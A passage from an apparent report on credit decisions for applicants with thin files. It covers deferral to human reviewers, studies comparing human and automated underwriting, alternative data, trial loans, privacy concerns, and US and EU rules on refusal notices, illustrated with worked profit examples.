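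The 1,000 applicants with identical, nearly empty files show how good a reviewer has to be. With a profit of $50 on a repaid loan and a loss of $950 on a default, as before, the lender can expect to gain $30 from approving someone in the half with a 2% risk and to lose $130 from approving someone in the half with an 18% risk. The model refuses them all and earns nothing. Now suppose a reviewer approves a share s of the low-risk applicants and a share f of the high-risk ones. Before the reviewer's pay, the lender's gain per applicant is

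gain = 0.5 × 30 × s − 0.5 × 130 × f = 15s − 65f

| Reviewer | Low-risk applicants approved | High-risk applicants approved | Gain per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | −$25 |
| Right about 80% of each half | 80% | 20% | −$1 |
| Right about 90% of each half | 90% | 10% | $7 |
| Always right | 100% | 0% | $15 |

A lender loses money even when four out of five of a reviewer's approvals are good, because one bad loan cancels the profit from more than four good ones.

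### Learning to defer

Chow's rule for abstention applies the same penalty to every case the model declines to decide. But reviewers are better at some cases than others, and a lender can train its model to hand over the cases that reviewers judge better than it does. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced this approach, called learning to defer, in *Predict Responsibly* (2018).

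The training data must include the facts of each past case, the outcome, and what the reviewer decided. From these, the method in Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) learns a classifier, which makes predictions, and a rejector, which chooses who handles each case. The aim is to minimize the total cost of mistakes, counting the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the reviewer's on the rest. The ideal rejector therefore hands over a case whenever

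reviewer's expected cost of mistakes + cost of the review < model's expected cost of mistakes

This total is hard to minimize directly because it jumps whenever a case moves between the model and the reviewer. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth approximation. For loans, the model would choose among "repay", "default" and "defer". Each past case that the reviewer got right counts as an example of "defer" as well as of its true outcome. They prove that, with enough data, this method leads to the best possible division of work. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) says the method also lets the model concentrate on cases that the reviewer gets wrong, whereas the 2018 method does not let the model adapt to the reviewer.

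In this example, the rule applies to two groups with the same predicted risk of 10%, and each review costs $5. After interviewing people with nearly empty files, the reviewer is right about 90% of them. The reviewer learns nothing new from interviewing people with long files, and approves one in five of them at random.

| | Nearly empty files | Long files |
|---|---|---|
| Model's cost of mistakes, per person | $45 | $45 |
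| Reviewer's cost of mistakes, per person | $38 | $55 |
| Reviewer's cost with the $5 fee | $43 | $60 |
| Who decides | Reviewer | Model |

Chow's rule would treat the two groups alike. Mozannar and Sontag point out that a reviewer may have information the model lacks, and that the difficulty is deciding when to defer without that information. For thin files, the number of accounts gives the lender a clue, since it is available to the model even though the applicant's interview answers are not.

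Reviewers are hard to evaluate because, with selective labels, a lender can check only their approvals. In the example, 3.6% of the people approved by the 90% reviewer would default, compared with 5.2% for the 80% reviewer. A lender needs about 2,500 loans to people with such files to estimate a default rate to within 0.8 percentage points, half of that difference.

*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* describes a way to choose which cases to show a reviewer, so that the model learns where the reviewer goes wrong from as few examples as possible. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses the problem that reviewers change over time. Much of the testing has been on tasks unlike lending. One test in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used three "experts" made from people's labels for small photographs, with noise added until each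 was right about 44% of the time. The method learned to send photos to the more suitable experts, but it had the correct label for every photo, and a lender would not have the correct answer for every applicant.

### Human against machine in auto lending

The largest direct comparison of human and automated underwriting is *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021). It covers a top-ten US auto lender that introduced an automated system in 2013 while keeping its human underwriters. The lender assigned each application at random, with equal odds, to a human underwriter or the automated system. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

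The machine's loans earned a profit of about 29%, compared with 26.4% for the human underwriters' loans. The machine's loans were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a relative reduction of 6.8%, and their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher.

Part of the machine's lead came from the underwriters' incentives. For high-risk borrowers, the lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value. Underwriters competed with other lenders for each loan, and they favored risky borrowers just below that limit, where they could offer better terms. Among loans just under the limit, the machine's loans had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' after three years.

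The machine's profit lead also grew with complexity, which Jansen and colleagues define as the expected size of the error in predicting whether a loan will default. The lead was 1.8 points for most borrowers but 4.2 points for those with both a low credit score and high debts relative to income. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on riskier and more complex ones.

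This may be weak evidence against sending thin files to a human reviewer. The researchers mention thin files as a possible source of complexity but don't report results for them. A long file full of late payments can also make default hard to predict, so the complexity result may not apply to short histories. The experiment also had people and the machine work separately, so it doesn't show what a person could add to the machine's prediction.

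### Lenders who could adjust the machine's advice

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested that combination on trade credit, in which suppliers let business customers pay later. The 428 suppliers in the experiment used a platform that scored their customers with a neural network and recommended a credit limit for each. On November 30, 2018, the platform gave a random half of the suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit and told them to use it if they had private information about the customer.

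Suppliers with the slider began to depart further from the recommendations, without lending more in total. Over the next two months, the share of their credit that customers failed to pay on time fell by 13% more than it did for the other suppliers. (A payment counted as late after a single day, a much looser standard than the 90 days usual in consumer lending.)

Nearly all of this improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts. For public companies, and for private ones with accounts, the machine did just as well alone. (The working paper's abstract seems to report the reverse for opaque borrowers, but the abstract of the 2020 version, *Machine plus man*, matches the results.) Suppliers also made larger adjustments for newer customers. They told the researchers that they investigate customers carefully at the start, when the model has few transactions to learn from.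 But their adjustments didn't improve results significantly more for new customers than for old ones.

This is the best experimental evidence that human judgment helps most when a model has little data, but it covers only two months, the researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and one of them sat on the platform's advisory board. Suppliers also know their customers from orders, deliveries and conversations, information a bank doesn't have when it reviews a stranger's credit card application. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider did worse on late payment, perhaps because they accepted more risk to win sales.

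### Interviews, targets and tired loan officers

A newer study, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), is closer to how a lender would send cases to a human reviewer in practice. It examined about 18,500 loans that a Chinese company made to small-business owners in 2024. An AI model first recommended whether to lend, how much and at what rate. A randomly assigned loan officer then interviewed the applicant online for about half an hour and made the final decision.

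Officers often departed from the model's advice. It had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved, and on average they lent more, for longer and at lower rates than it suggested. The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 13,377 yuan on the model's terms. Officers did slightly better than the model on 52% of loans, but a few large losses outweighed these gains. These results are less favorable than the paper's introduction, where Chen and colleagues write that officers raised profits on average.

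The officers' average contribution matters less than the conditions that raised or lowered it. Officers contributed more when their notes recorded facts the model didn't have, such as a son's offer to help with payments, the reason for a lawsuit, or how reliably a builder's clients paid. They contributed less when they came from the applicant's hometown, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working at peak hours or close to a holiday.

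| Influence on officers' decisions | Change in profit, as a share of the loan |
|---|---|
| New information from the interview | +0.2 to +0.5 points |
| Personal ties, weak supervision and approval targets | −0.6 to −1.1 points |
| Distrust of the model, and fatigue | −0.2 to −1.6 points |

These are correlations. The study also covers only approved loans, so it can't show how often officers wrongly refused someone. The figures still suggest that the benefit of an interview is small enough that poor incentives or a heavy workload could erase it. In July 2024, the company began to judge officers partly on how their loans performed. After that, information from interviews became more valuable and conflicts of interest did less harm, but fatigue and distrust of the model did more harm.

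Two experiments at lenders tested what information loan officers should see. In *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), some officers could see the main reasons for an algorithm's recommendation. Lu said in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) that these officers did not overrule the algorithm much more often, but they chose better which recommendations to overrule, mainly those where the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other. This reduced wrongful refusals without a significant rise in bad loans. Officers who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

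In the second experiment, at an Asian microloan company, reviewers improved markedly when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations (Lu and Zhang, 2025, *1 + 1 > 2?*). An explanation of a score based on one account would give a reviewer little to check, so the extra information probably matters more for thin files.

### Mortgages for people without scores

US mortgage lenders have long used human review for people without credit scores. In manual underwriting, a person applies the program's rules to the applicant's documents instead of relying on an automated approval. Under Fannie Mae's *Eligibility Requirements for Loans with Nontraditional Credit* (2025), the lender must document a credit history from other sources for each borrower without a score, unless the automated system can assess the borrower's cash flow from bank records. If the system doesn't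 approve the loan, the lender may still be able to underwrite it manually.

Manual underwriting is uncommon even at the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages for many first-time buyers. *Updated Analysis on Positive Rental History* (Lin and Perry, 2024) reports 39,177 manually underwritten purchase loans from October 2022 to August 2024, or 3.6% of the total. These borrowers had an average FICO score of 642, so many of them had scores and needed review for some other reason. The paper gives delinquency rates for some automatically approved loans but not for manually underwritten ones.

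There seem to be no good public figures on how manually underwritten loans to people without credit scores perform. American Banker's older article *FHA Paying More Attention to 'Thin File' Applicants* quotes a credit-bureau executive who called hand-documented payment histories "rife with fraud" and said the loans had performed poorly. His company sold verified histories, so he had an interest in that view. He gave no default rate in the quoted remarks.

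Manual review of a related group, applicants with low credit scores and high debts, seems to have achieved little. In 2016, the FHA began to let algorithms approve more applicants with scores below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income. Gao, Yi and Zhang, in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, find that lending to these applicants rose substantially, with little change in default risk among borrowers with similar recorded characteristics. The added credit went disproportionately to White and higher-income borrowers. The FHA nevertheless required manual underwriting again in 2019 for people with low scores and high debts (Brooks, *Manual Underwriting for Higher-Risk FHA Loans*, 2019).

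That order shows how sending an application to a reviewer can amount to refusing it. According to Banker & Tradesman's *New Standards Expected to Depress FHA Mortgage Activity Among Small Lenders*, many small lenders won't underwrite loans manually because the work is expensive and the loans are harder to sell to investors. Such a lender has in effect turned down any applicant it flags for review. However, the people covered by the 2016 policy had low scores rather than missing ones, and a reviewer may have more to learn about someone with no credit record than about someone with a bad one.

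### Withholding a prediction or showing it with a warning

A lender that sends a case to a reviewer must also decide whether to show the reviewer the model's prediction. *Unequal Uncertainty*, by Holli Sargeant, Mackenzie Jorgensen and colleagues, compares two designs under UK law. In selective abstention, the system hides uncertain predictions and the reviewer decides those cases unaided. In selective friction, the reviewer sees every prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones.

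Their main argument rests on the Equality Act 2010. They think neither design is likely to count as direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Uncertainty also depends on data quality and many other things, so it is too loose a stand-in for membership of a group. The greater risk is indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. They apply the legal test to abstention in three steps:

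1. The lender must have a rule that it applies to everyone. The uncertainty threshold is one.
2. The rule must put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. If the group's predictions are more often uncertain, more of its members face the delays and inconsistency of manual review.
3. The lender can still defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as fewer wrongful refusals. It would have to show that unaided reviewers really do make fewer mistakes, and that no less discriminatory method would do.

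Abstention is hardest to defend at the third step of the legal test, because the lender could have recalibrated the model, set thresholds for each group, or used a warning instead. A warning keeps everyone in the same process and preserves information that could help the reviewer. Sargeant and colleagues therefore consider warnings easier to defend, though not automatically lawful. If warnings led officers to refuse more people from a protected group, the lender might fail the same test.

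Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, UK data protection law has allowed most fully automated credit decisions if the lender provides safeguards, including a right to contest the decision. Those safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved, which gives lenders a reason to add a reviewer who merely approves what the model recommends. To discourage this, Sargeant and colleagues propose that lenders record each flag, whether the reviewer agreed with the model, and why.

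The legal argument assumes that under-represented applicants get more uncertain predictions, which may not be true for thin files. Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which is lower for someone with a nearly empty file and a 10% risk than for someone with a long record of missed payments and a 30% risk. A protected group with many thin files might therefore not be flagged more often.

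Sargeant and colleagues leave open whether a warning improves decisions. An officer might ignore the flag and accept a bad prediction, or take it as a reason to refuse someone the model rated as safe. They find the second mistake more troubling, since it could fall mainly on groups the officer already distrusts. In a US case about prison sentences, Wisconsin's supreme court required written warnings on reports of a defendant's predicted risk. Critics doubted that this would make judges more skeptical, because judges can't easily evaluate the tool and tend to stay close to any number they have seen.

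Sargeant and colleagues also cite evidence that most people who override a model do no better than chance or favor groups that are already advantaged. They describe it as evidence about lenders, but it comes from a study of bail judges by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023). The study suggests caution about overrides in general, but the lending experiments above are a better guide to loan officers.

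Neither design supplies the missing facts when a file is nearly empty. A more useful warning would name what is missing, for example "one account, seven months old, no rent record", so the reviewer knows what to ask for.

### When escalation is worth its cost

A half-hour interview costs $15 if the officer's time costs $30 an hour. In the example at the start of this section, even a perfect reviewer would gain only $15 per applicant, so an interview could never make a net profit. If the loans were ten times as large, with profits and losses in proportion, the reviewer who is right 90% of the time would gain $70 per applicant before the cost of the interview and $55 after it. Interviews therefore make more sense for mortgages, car loans and small-business loans than for a first credit card.

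Delay reduces the gain. If a tenth of the low-risk applicants whom the reviewer would have approved go to another lender while they wait, the gain on the small loan falls from $7 to $5.65. High-risk applicants may have fewer alternatives and be more willing to wait, which would leave the lender with a worse mix of borrowers.

Profit is also a poor indicator of bias. Suppose the reviewer approves 90% of low-risk and 10% of high-risk applicants in one group, but only 45% and 5% in another. The second group still brings in $3.50 per applicant, so sending cases to the reviewer looks worthwhile for both groups, even though a low-risk applicant in the second is half as likely to get a loan. Both groups do better than under a model that refuses everyone with a nearly empty file. A lender should still compare approval and default rates by group and by officer, which is easier if it assigns cases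 to officers at random, as the Chinese company does.

The evidence favors escalation when the reviewer can obtain new facts, the loan is large enough to pay for the work, and the reviewer has no target that rewards approvals regardless of how the loans perform. The evidence is much weaker when the reviewer only rereads the file. No published experiment seems to have tested escalation on consumers with thin files, but a lender could do so by sending a random half of its flagged applicants to reviewers, letting the model decide on the rest, and comparing the profit per applicant. Refused applicants bring in nothing in either half, so the lender would not need to guess how they would have repaid. With the example's reviewer and about 5,500 reviewed applications, the margin of error would be about $3.50, small enough to distinguish a gain of $7 from none.

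## Collecting more data or making a small trial loan

A lender can also learn more about an applicant without using a reviewer, either by collecting another kind of data, such as bank-account records, or by lending the applicant a small amount and seeing whether they repay.

### What a missing fact is worth

The pool of 1,000 applicants with identical, nearly empty files, half with a 2% risk of default and half with 18%, shows how to put a price on new facts. Suppose the lender now offers a loan that earns $60 if the borrower repays and loses $600 if the borrower defaults. It breaks even at a risk of 60 ÷ 660, or 9.1%. If it lent to everyone, its average profit per loan would be

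0.90 × 60 − 0.10 × 600 = −$6

so without further facts it refuses the whole pool and earns nothing.

If the lender knew who was in the safer half, it would lend to those 500 people at an expected profit of $46.80 each. Spread over all 1,000 applicants, that is $23.40 per applicant, which is the most the lender should pay for data that reveal a person's risk. (Data that revealed who would actually default would be worth more, $54 per applicant, but no one sells such data.)

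A lender using real data will classify some people wrongly. If it approves a share s of the safer half and a share f of the riskier half, its gain per applicant is 23.4s − 29.4f.

| Share of each half that the data classify correctly | Value per applicant |
|---|---|
| 100% | $23.40 |
| 90% | $18.12 |
| 80% | $12.84 |
| 70% | $7.56 |
| 60% | $2.28 |
| 55% | $0 |

In the last row, a lender that followed the data would lose $0.36 per applicant. It would do better to keep refusing everyone, so the data are worth nothing.

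A lender with a limited budget for extra data should spend it on applicants who have few accounts and a predicted risk near the cut-off, because new information is most likely to change those decisions.

### Delivery orders in place of loan payments

Most studies of alternative data cover people who already have credit scores. *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Chioda, Gertler and colleagues, 2024) studies applicants whom Mexico's credit bureau could not score. They had applied for a card from RappiCard, a joint venture between a large bank and the delivery app Rappi. None had ever had a credit card, but all had accounts with Rappi, which records their orders.

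By March 2025, Chioda and colleagues had data on about 155,000 cards that RappiCard issued from November 2020 to May 2023. They counted a default if the cardholder fell at least 60 days behind within the first 12 months, and 22% did. Their XGBoost model reached an AUC of 0.796 on cards it had not trained on. That is in the range of RappiCard's own models for people with credit histories. It is also higher than in seven of nine studies from other middle-income countries, although default rates differ between these studies.

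Phone data improved the predictions more than order history did. Without data such as the phone's model, its operating system and how the person had come to use the app, the AUC fell from 0.796 to 0.672. Without the order history, it fell only to 0.770. These figures measure what each kind of data adds to all the others, so a small drop may mean that the rest of the data contain much the same information. The figures also differ between versions of the study. In the 2024 version, which had fewer cards and somewhat different data, the overall AUC was 0.752 and the phone data added only 0.044.

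The model was least accurate for people who had rarely used the app.

| Orders before applying | AUC |
|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 0.741 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.774 |
| 6 to 12 | 0.764 |
| 12 to 27 | 0.782 |
| 27 or more | 0.850 |

Each row covers about 6,200 test cards, so the small dip in the middle is probably chance, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is not. That difference resembles Blattner and Nelson's finding that VantageScore was less accurate for applicants with few accounts. A new source can therefore also have little data on some applicants, so a lender that adds one should record how much data it has on each applicant, as it should with the credit file.

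An AUC of 0.741 may still be useful. A model that placed every applicant in the correct half of the pool would have an AUC of only 0.72, but that information would be worth $23.40 per applicant.

The AUCs cover only people who got a card. RappiCard had chosen them with a few simple rules, and in the 2024 data about one application in five led to a card. Because of selective labels, nobody knows how well the model would rank the other applicants. RappiCard was still satisfied enough with the model to plan to use it.

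A lender might also want to predict profit directly, since a cardholder who never defaults may bring in little interest. In the forthcoming *Journal of Financial Economics* version of their paper, Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues (2026) report that using a model that predicts profit earned about as much as using one that predicts default.

### "Invisible primes"

Some people with thin credit files and low scores would be safe borrowers. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) looks for them in data from Upstart, a US personal loan platform that also considers education and work history. Carmichael worked for Upstart, though the authors write that their agreement with the company protected their independence. They compared Upstart's decisions with those of a "traditional" model that doesn't use such information. Upstart had developed that model with the CFPB for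 reports to regulators.

According to the published version of *Invisible Primes*, Upstart approves 15% to 30% of the low-scoring applicants whom traditional models reject, and it offers them lower interest rates.

Upstart's model uses both different data and a different algorithm from the traditional model. To separate the two effects, the 2022 draft gave the extra data to the traditional model, a logistic regression. The data accounted for about two-thirds of Upstart's advantage in AUC, and the algorithm accounted for the rest. The published version also reports that the data matter most for invisible primes, while the algorithm contributes more where credit reports are fuller, which makes sense if thin files contain too little information.

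The draft reports that among borrowers Upstart funded, credit scores below 700 did not predict default on their Upstart loans at all. This could partly be due to selection. If Upstart lends to someone with a score of 600 only when their job and education look good, its low-scoring borrowers will be safer than other people with the same score. But the draft reports that credit scores are also weak predictors for rejected applicants, so selection is less likely to be the whole explanation.

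### Bank-account records

Phone models and college degrees are indirect evidence of whether someone can repay. Bank records show more directly how much money comes in, how much goes out and how often the account runs low. *Alternative Data* (2026), an article in the Federal Reserve publication *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, distinguishes summaries of these flows from records of each transaction. It describes financial data as the most promising kind for responsible use, especially in underwriting small loans.

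That is a regulator's judgment rather than a measurement. The usual source of independent evidence is a 2019 study by FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, which examined data from six nonbank lenders. It found that measures of cash flow predicted default about as well as traditional credit scores, and that combining the two often improved predictions. But the lenders had already approved these borrowers, so the study, like RappiCard's data, doesn't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

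Many people with thin credit files have had a bank account for years, and their cash-flow data could supply much of the missing information. It would be less useful for assessing a recent immigrant whose bank account is as new as their credit card, or someone who earns and spends cash. In Mexico, only 37% of people have a bank account, according to Chioda and colleagues.

### Affirm's account of its new model

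Affirm, one of the largest "buy now, pay later" lenders, began using a new underwriting model at US checkouts in September 2026. The model is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models. According to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026), it learns from the order and timing of events in a credit history and approves some people whom the company's earlier models declined, including people with no FICO score. PYMNTS, a trade publication, is essentially repeating the company's own description.

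PYMNTS's *Affirm Bets on Where Borrowers Are Headed* (2026) gives the example of two people who have missed the same number of payments. One had a bad year and has since paid everything on time, while the other has just begun to fall behind. A model that counts only missed payments could treat them alike.

Learning from the sequence of events in a credit file is a plausible improvement for people whose files record many events. But a file with one account and seven on-time payments has almost no sequence to learn from, so any gain for the thinnest files probably comes from other data. Affirm also considers the purchase itself and how the customer has repaid the company before. In January 2026, it described adding bank-account information for customers who choose to link an account.

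Approving more people also doesn't show that a model has judged them correctly. In *Affirm’s underwriting approach and advantage*, Affirm's president, Michalek, reports delinquency rates three to four times lower than on traditional credit cards, but he wrote that before the new model existed. The comparison also reflects differences between the products, since Affirm makes a new decision on every purchase and a card issuer usually approves a customer once. An independent test would need default rates for the newly approved customers, preferably alongside the rates the model had predicted.

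### Lending a little to find out

Affirm's purchase-by-purchase decisions resemble a trial loan. The lender approves an uncertain applicant for a small amount, sees whether they repay, updates its estimate of the risk and then decides whether to lend more. This builds the repayment record that a thin file lacks.

A single repaid loan, however, is weak evidence. Suppose the lender gives everyone in the pool a trial loan a tenth of the usual size, so that it earns $6 or loses $60. About 490 people in the safer half will repay, but so will 410 in the riskier half. By Bayes' rule, the risk for someone who has repaid once is

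(490 × 2% + 410 × 18%) ÷ 900 = 9.3%

which is still above the 9.1% break-even point. A default tells the lender much more. Of the 100 people who default, 90 come from the riskier half, and the estimated risk for this group rises to 16.4%.

| Trial loans repaid | People left | From the safer half | Estimated risk | Expected profit on a full loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 10.0% | −$6.00 |
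| 1 | 900 | 490 | 9.3% | −$1.31 |
| 2 | 816 | 480 | 8.6% | $3.31 |
| 3 | 746 | 471 | 7.9% | $7.79 |

Two rounds of trial loans would cost the lender about $720. One full loan to each of the 816 people who repaid both would then earn about $2,700, for a net gain of $2 per applicant. That is far below $23.40, because the lender still can't tell which half most applicants belong to.

The gain grows if customers stay. A lender that makes five full loans in a row to these people, dropping anyone who defaults, would earn about $38 per original applicant. It could have skipped the trials and offered full loans from the start, but the first two rounds would then have cost about $7,200 instead of $720, because full loans are larger.

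The lender could earn less than this calculation suggests for several reasons. If opening and servicing each trial loan costs even a little over $1, the $2 gain from a single full loan disappears. Other lenders can also see a good repayment record in the credit file, and if they lured away three-quarters of the people who had repaid twice, the first lender would lose money on the plan. Some borrowers may repay a small loan mainly to qualify for a large one. The table's figures are also based on the assumption that each loan is an independent test, but someone may repay three loans in a row because they kept the same job for a year.

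RappiCard's early lending worked much like a large trial. Credit limits averaged about 4,600 pesos, and the interest rate averaged 78% a year. Even at that rate, a typical card seems to have lost about 13 pesos a month, based on adding up the average monthly revenues and costs that Chioda and colleagues list. This estimate is rough because the averages may not all cover the same cards. The lending also gave the company a record of who repaid, which it needed to train the model.

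### Approving some refused applicants at random

A lender that has always refused a certain kind of applicant lacks examples of whether such applicants repay, rather than facts about the applicants themselves. It can get those examples by approving a random sample of them.

In the earlier example, a lender refused 1,000 people a year who had one recent store account, because its model put their risk of default at 20% when it was really 8%. The lender earns $60 if a borrower repays and loses $600 if they default, so it would earn an average of $7.20 per loan if the risk is 8% and lose $72 if it is 20%. It could test this by approving 100 of these applicants at random. It should see about 8 defaults if the risk is 8% and about 20 if it is 20%. If it takes 13 or fewer defaults as a sign of the lower risk, it will draw the wrong conclusion no more than about 5% of the time.

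At worst, the experiment should cost about $7,200. If the risk turns out to be 8%, the lender can earn about $7,200 each year by approving all 1,000 people. Over five years of such lending, the expected gain covers the experiment's cost if the lender thinks there is at least a one-in-six chance that its model is wrong in this way.

The lender can keep its normal approvals and randomize only among the people it would have refused, so nobody loses a loan because of the experiment.

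Lee and colleagues propose making such loans more often when the model is more uncertain. They distinguish this from affirmative action because the extra approvals depend on uncertainty instead of group membership. In their simulations, even simple versions improved measures of fairness without reducing the lender's overall returns. They have not tested the idea on real loans. Also, a lender that measured uncertainty by how much retrained models disagree would seldom pick people with nearly empty files.

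One objection Lee and colleagues describe is that two nearly identical applicants may get different answers, which many people would consider unfair. They cite research suggesting that people judge randomness partly by how familiar the procedure is. Another objection is that learning can be slow. In an earlier simulation they cite, strategies with some randomness did not overtake a fixed rule until the 50th round. A lender that waited a year for the results of each round of loans would need 50 years. The store-account experiment is quicker because it is designed to answer only one narrow question.

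### What happens to the borrowers

Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman ran the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2010. A South African consumer lender agreed to reconsider a random selection of applicants it had narrowly rejected. The loans had annual rates of about 200%, but borrowers still ended up better off on average across a wide range of outcomes, and there was some evidence that the lender made money on them too. The experiment did not specifically select people with thin files.

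Di Maggio and colleagues cite a less encouraging 2011 study by Brian Melzer, who found that access to payday loans made it harder for low-income households to pay important bills. Their own results are closer to Karlan and Zinman's. Upstart automatically rejects anyone whose debt payments exceed half their income or who filed for bankruptcy within the past three years, so the researchers compared applicants just on either side of each cutoff. Those who could borrow did better financially afterwards. But applicants with heavy debts or a recent bankruptcy usually have plenty of credit history, so this comparison is also only indirect evidence about first-time borrowers.

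Jeremy Burke, Julian Jamison and colleagues tested a "credit builder" loan at a US credit union, in which the borrower makes the payments first and receives the money at the end. They found no average effect on credit scores, but people without an existing installment loan tended to benefit, while those who already had one did worse, mainly because they fell behind on their other debts. A trial loan therefore seems safest for someone whose credit file is thin because they owe nothing.

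A borrower who defaults on a trial loan is left with a damaged credit record as well as a small debt. In the United States, the default can stay in their credit file for up to seven years, and since the file contains little else, it will largely determine their next score. Bad luck alone can cause a default. About 10 of the 100 people in the pool who default on the first trial loan belong to the safer half. At RappiCard, the 22% delinquency rate means that about 34,000 people fell seriously behind on their first credit card.

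The lender's profit calculation doesn't include these costs. Suppose a recorded default costs a borrower $100 in later refusals and higher rates. About 184 people in the pool would default over two rounds of trial loans, at a total cost to them of $18,400. The trials would still benefit applicants as a whole if a good record were worth more than about $22.50 to each of the 816 people who repaid twice, which seems likely if it gets them a car loan or a mortgage. However, the people who defaulted would bear the costs without sharing in that benefit.

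A lender can reduce the harm from a failed trial loan by keeping the first limit very small, charging no late fees during the trial, or asking for a down payment or deposit, though requiring money upfront excludes people with no savings. The lender could also choose not to report missed payments on trial loans to the credit bureaus, since most reporting is voluntary, but other lenders would then have less reason to trust good records from these loans.

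### Privacy and proxies

Collecting more data usually intrudes further on applicants' privacy. Rappi delivers groceries, alcohol and medicine, and the records in the Mexican study list each item, its price and the location of the store. Adding the full order history to the other data raised the model's AUC by only 0.026, which means it ranked about 3 more pairs of borrowers in 100 correctly. The gain may be even smaller for people with the fewest orders. A lender could reasonably decide that such a small gain doesn't justify keeping a record of someone's pharmacy orders.

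Asking for consent doesn't fully protect people who decline to share their data. Suppose the lender invites everyone in the pool to link a bank account, and 400 people from the safer half accept but only 100 from the riskier half do. The 500 who decline have an average risk of 14.8%, compared with 10% for the whole pool. The lender then has more reason than before to refuse them, including the 100 safe borrowers who declined only because they value their privacy.

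New data can also stand in for traits that a lender should not use. The type of phone someone owns is partly a measure of income, and a degree or a neighborhood can be a proxy for race. In the Mexican data, facts about the applicant's neighborhood added just 0.001 to the AUC. One reason could be that phones and shopping habits already reveal where a person lives. If so, the remaining data could still act as a proxy for race after a lender dropped the neighborhood facts.

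Hiding a trait from a model can hurt the group that doing so is meant to protect. In the 2024 version of their paper, Chioda and colleagues trained separate models for men and women, which Mexican law allows. The women's model approved 12.3% of the women whom a single shared model would have refused, and refused only 4.0% of those whom the shared model would have approved. By a rough calculation from these figures, women's approval rate rose by 3 or 4 percentage points. Men's approval rate barely changed, and the default rate stayed at about 10%. The AUC was also almost the same (0.750 against 0.752), which shows that it is a poor guide to who gets a loan.

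### Who loses when screening improves

In the pool, better information can only help applicants, because without it the lender refuses them all. In a group that the lender currently approves, better information can hurt some applicants. Suppose the riskier half had a 14% risk instead of 18%. The average risk would be 8%, and the lender would approve everyone at an expected profit of $7.20 per applicant. If it then learned who was in which half, it would refuse the riskier 500, whom it had approved only because it could not distinguish them from safer borrowers. Its expected profit would rise to $23.40 per applicant, but 430 of the people it refused would have repaid.

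Something similar seems to happen with Upstart's model. People whom only the traditional model would accept tend to be older, with longer credit histories, and are less likely to have gone to college. Di Maggio and colleagues also find that applicants whom Upstart rejected but another lender approved were more likely than Upstart's borrowers to default on their debts, even when their credit scores were high. So the extra data did help identify real risk, but a retired electrician with decades of good payments could reasonably object to being scored lower for not having a degree.

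The gains from better algorithms may be uneven as well. Chioda and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Andreas Fuster and colleagues, which held the data fixed and found that more sophisticated models benefited White borrowers more than Black and Latino ones. Before adopting a new source of data, a lender can run the old and new models on the same applicants and compare how access to credit would change by age, education and length of credit history. It could then offer small trial loans to some of the people who would lose access, to test the new model's predictions about them.

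## What the law requires when a file is too thin to judge

Lenders can test their scores on thin files, ask for more data or make trial loans, but no general rule in the United States or the European Union requires them to do so or to tell applicants how uncertain a score is. Existing rules address the problem indirectly, mostly by requiring lenders to explain refusals and check their models as a whole.

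| | Must the lender know how unreliable a score is? | Must it tell the applicant? | Must it act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US refusal notices | No | No, only the main reasons for refusal | No |
| US bank guidance | Recommended for the model as a whole | No | Recommended, but not enforceable |
| EU data protection law | Indirectly, through safeguards against error | No, but it must explain how the data led to the result | It must usually offer human review |
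| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes for the model, and sometimes for groups | No | It must provide human oversight |

### What a refusal notice tells the applicant

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, a US lender has 30 days to answer a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific. A lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, according to the passage of Regulation B quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*.

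The government's sample notices, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, include the reasons "No credit file", "Limited credit experience" and "Insufficient credit experience". An applicant can infer that a longer record would help, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why the short one counted against them. For example, under the official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

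Lenders can give "limited credit experience" as the reason for two different judgments. One lender's model might estimate an applicant's risk of default at 10% because 10% of people with similar files default. Another lender might refuse to score such files at all. The applicant would not learn from the stated reason whether the lender thought they were risky or couldn't tell.

The way lenders choose which reasons to give for a denial doesn't help either. One method the CFPB accepts compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark.

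| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of history | 10 | 45 | 35 |
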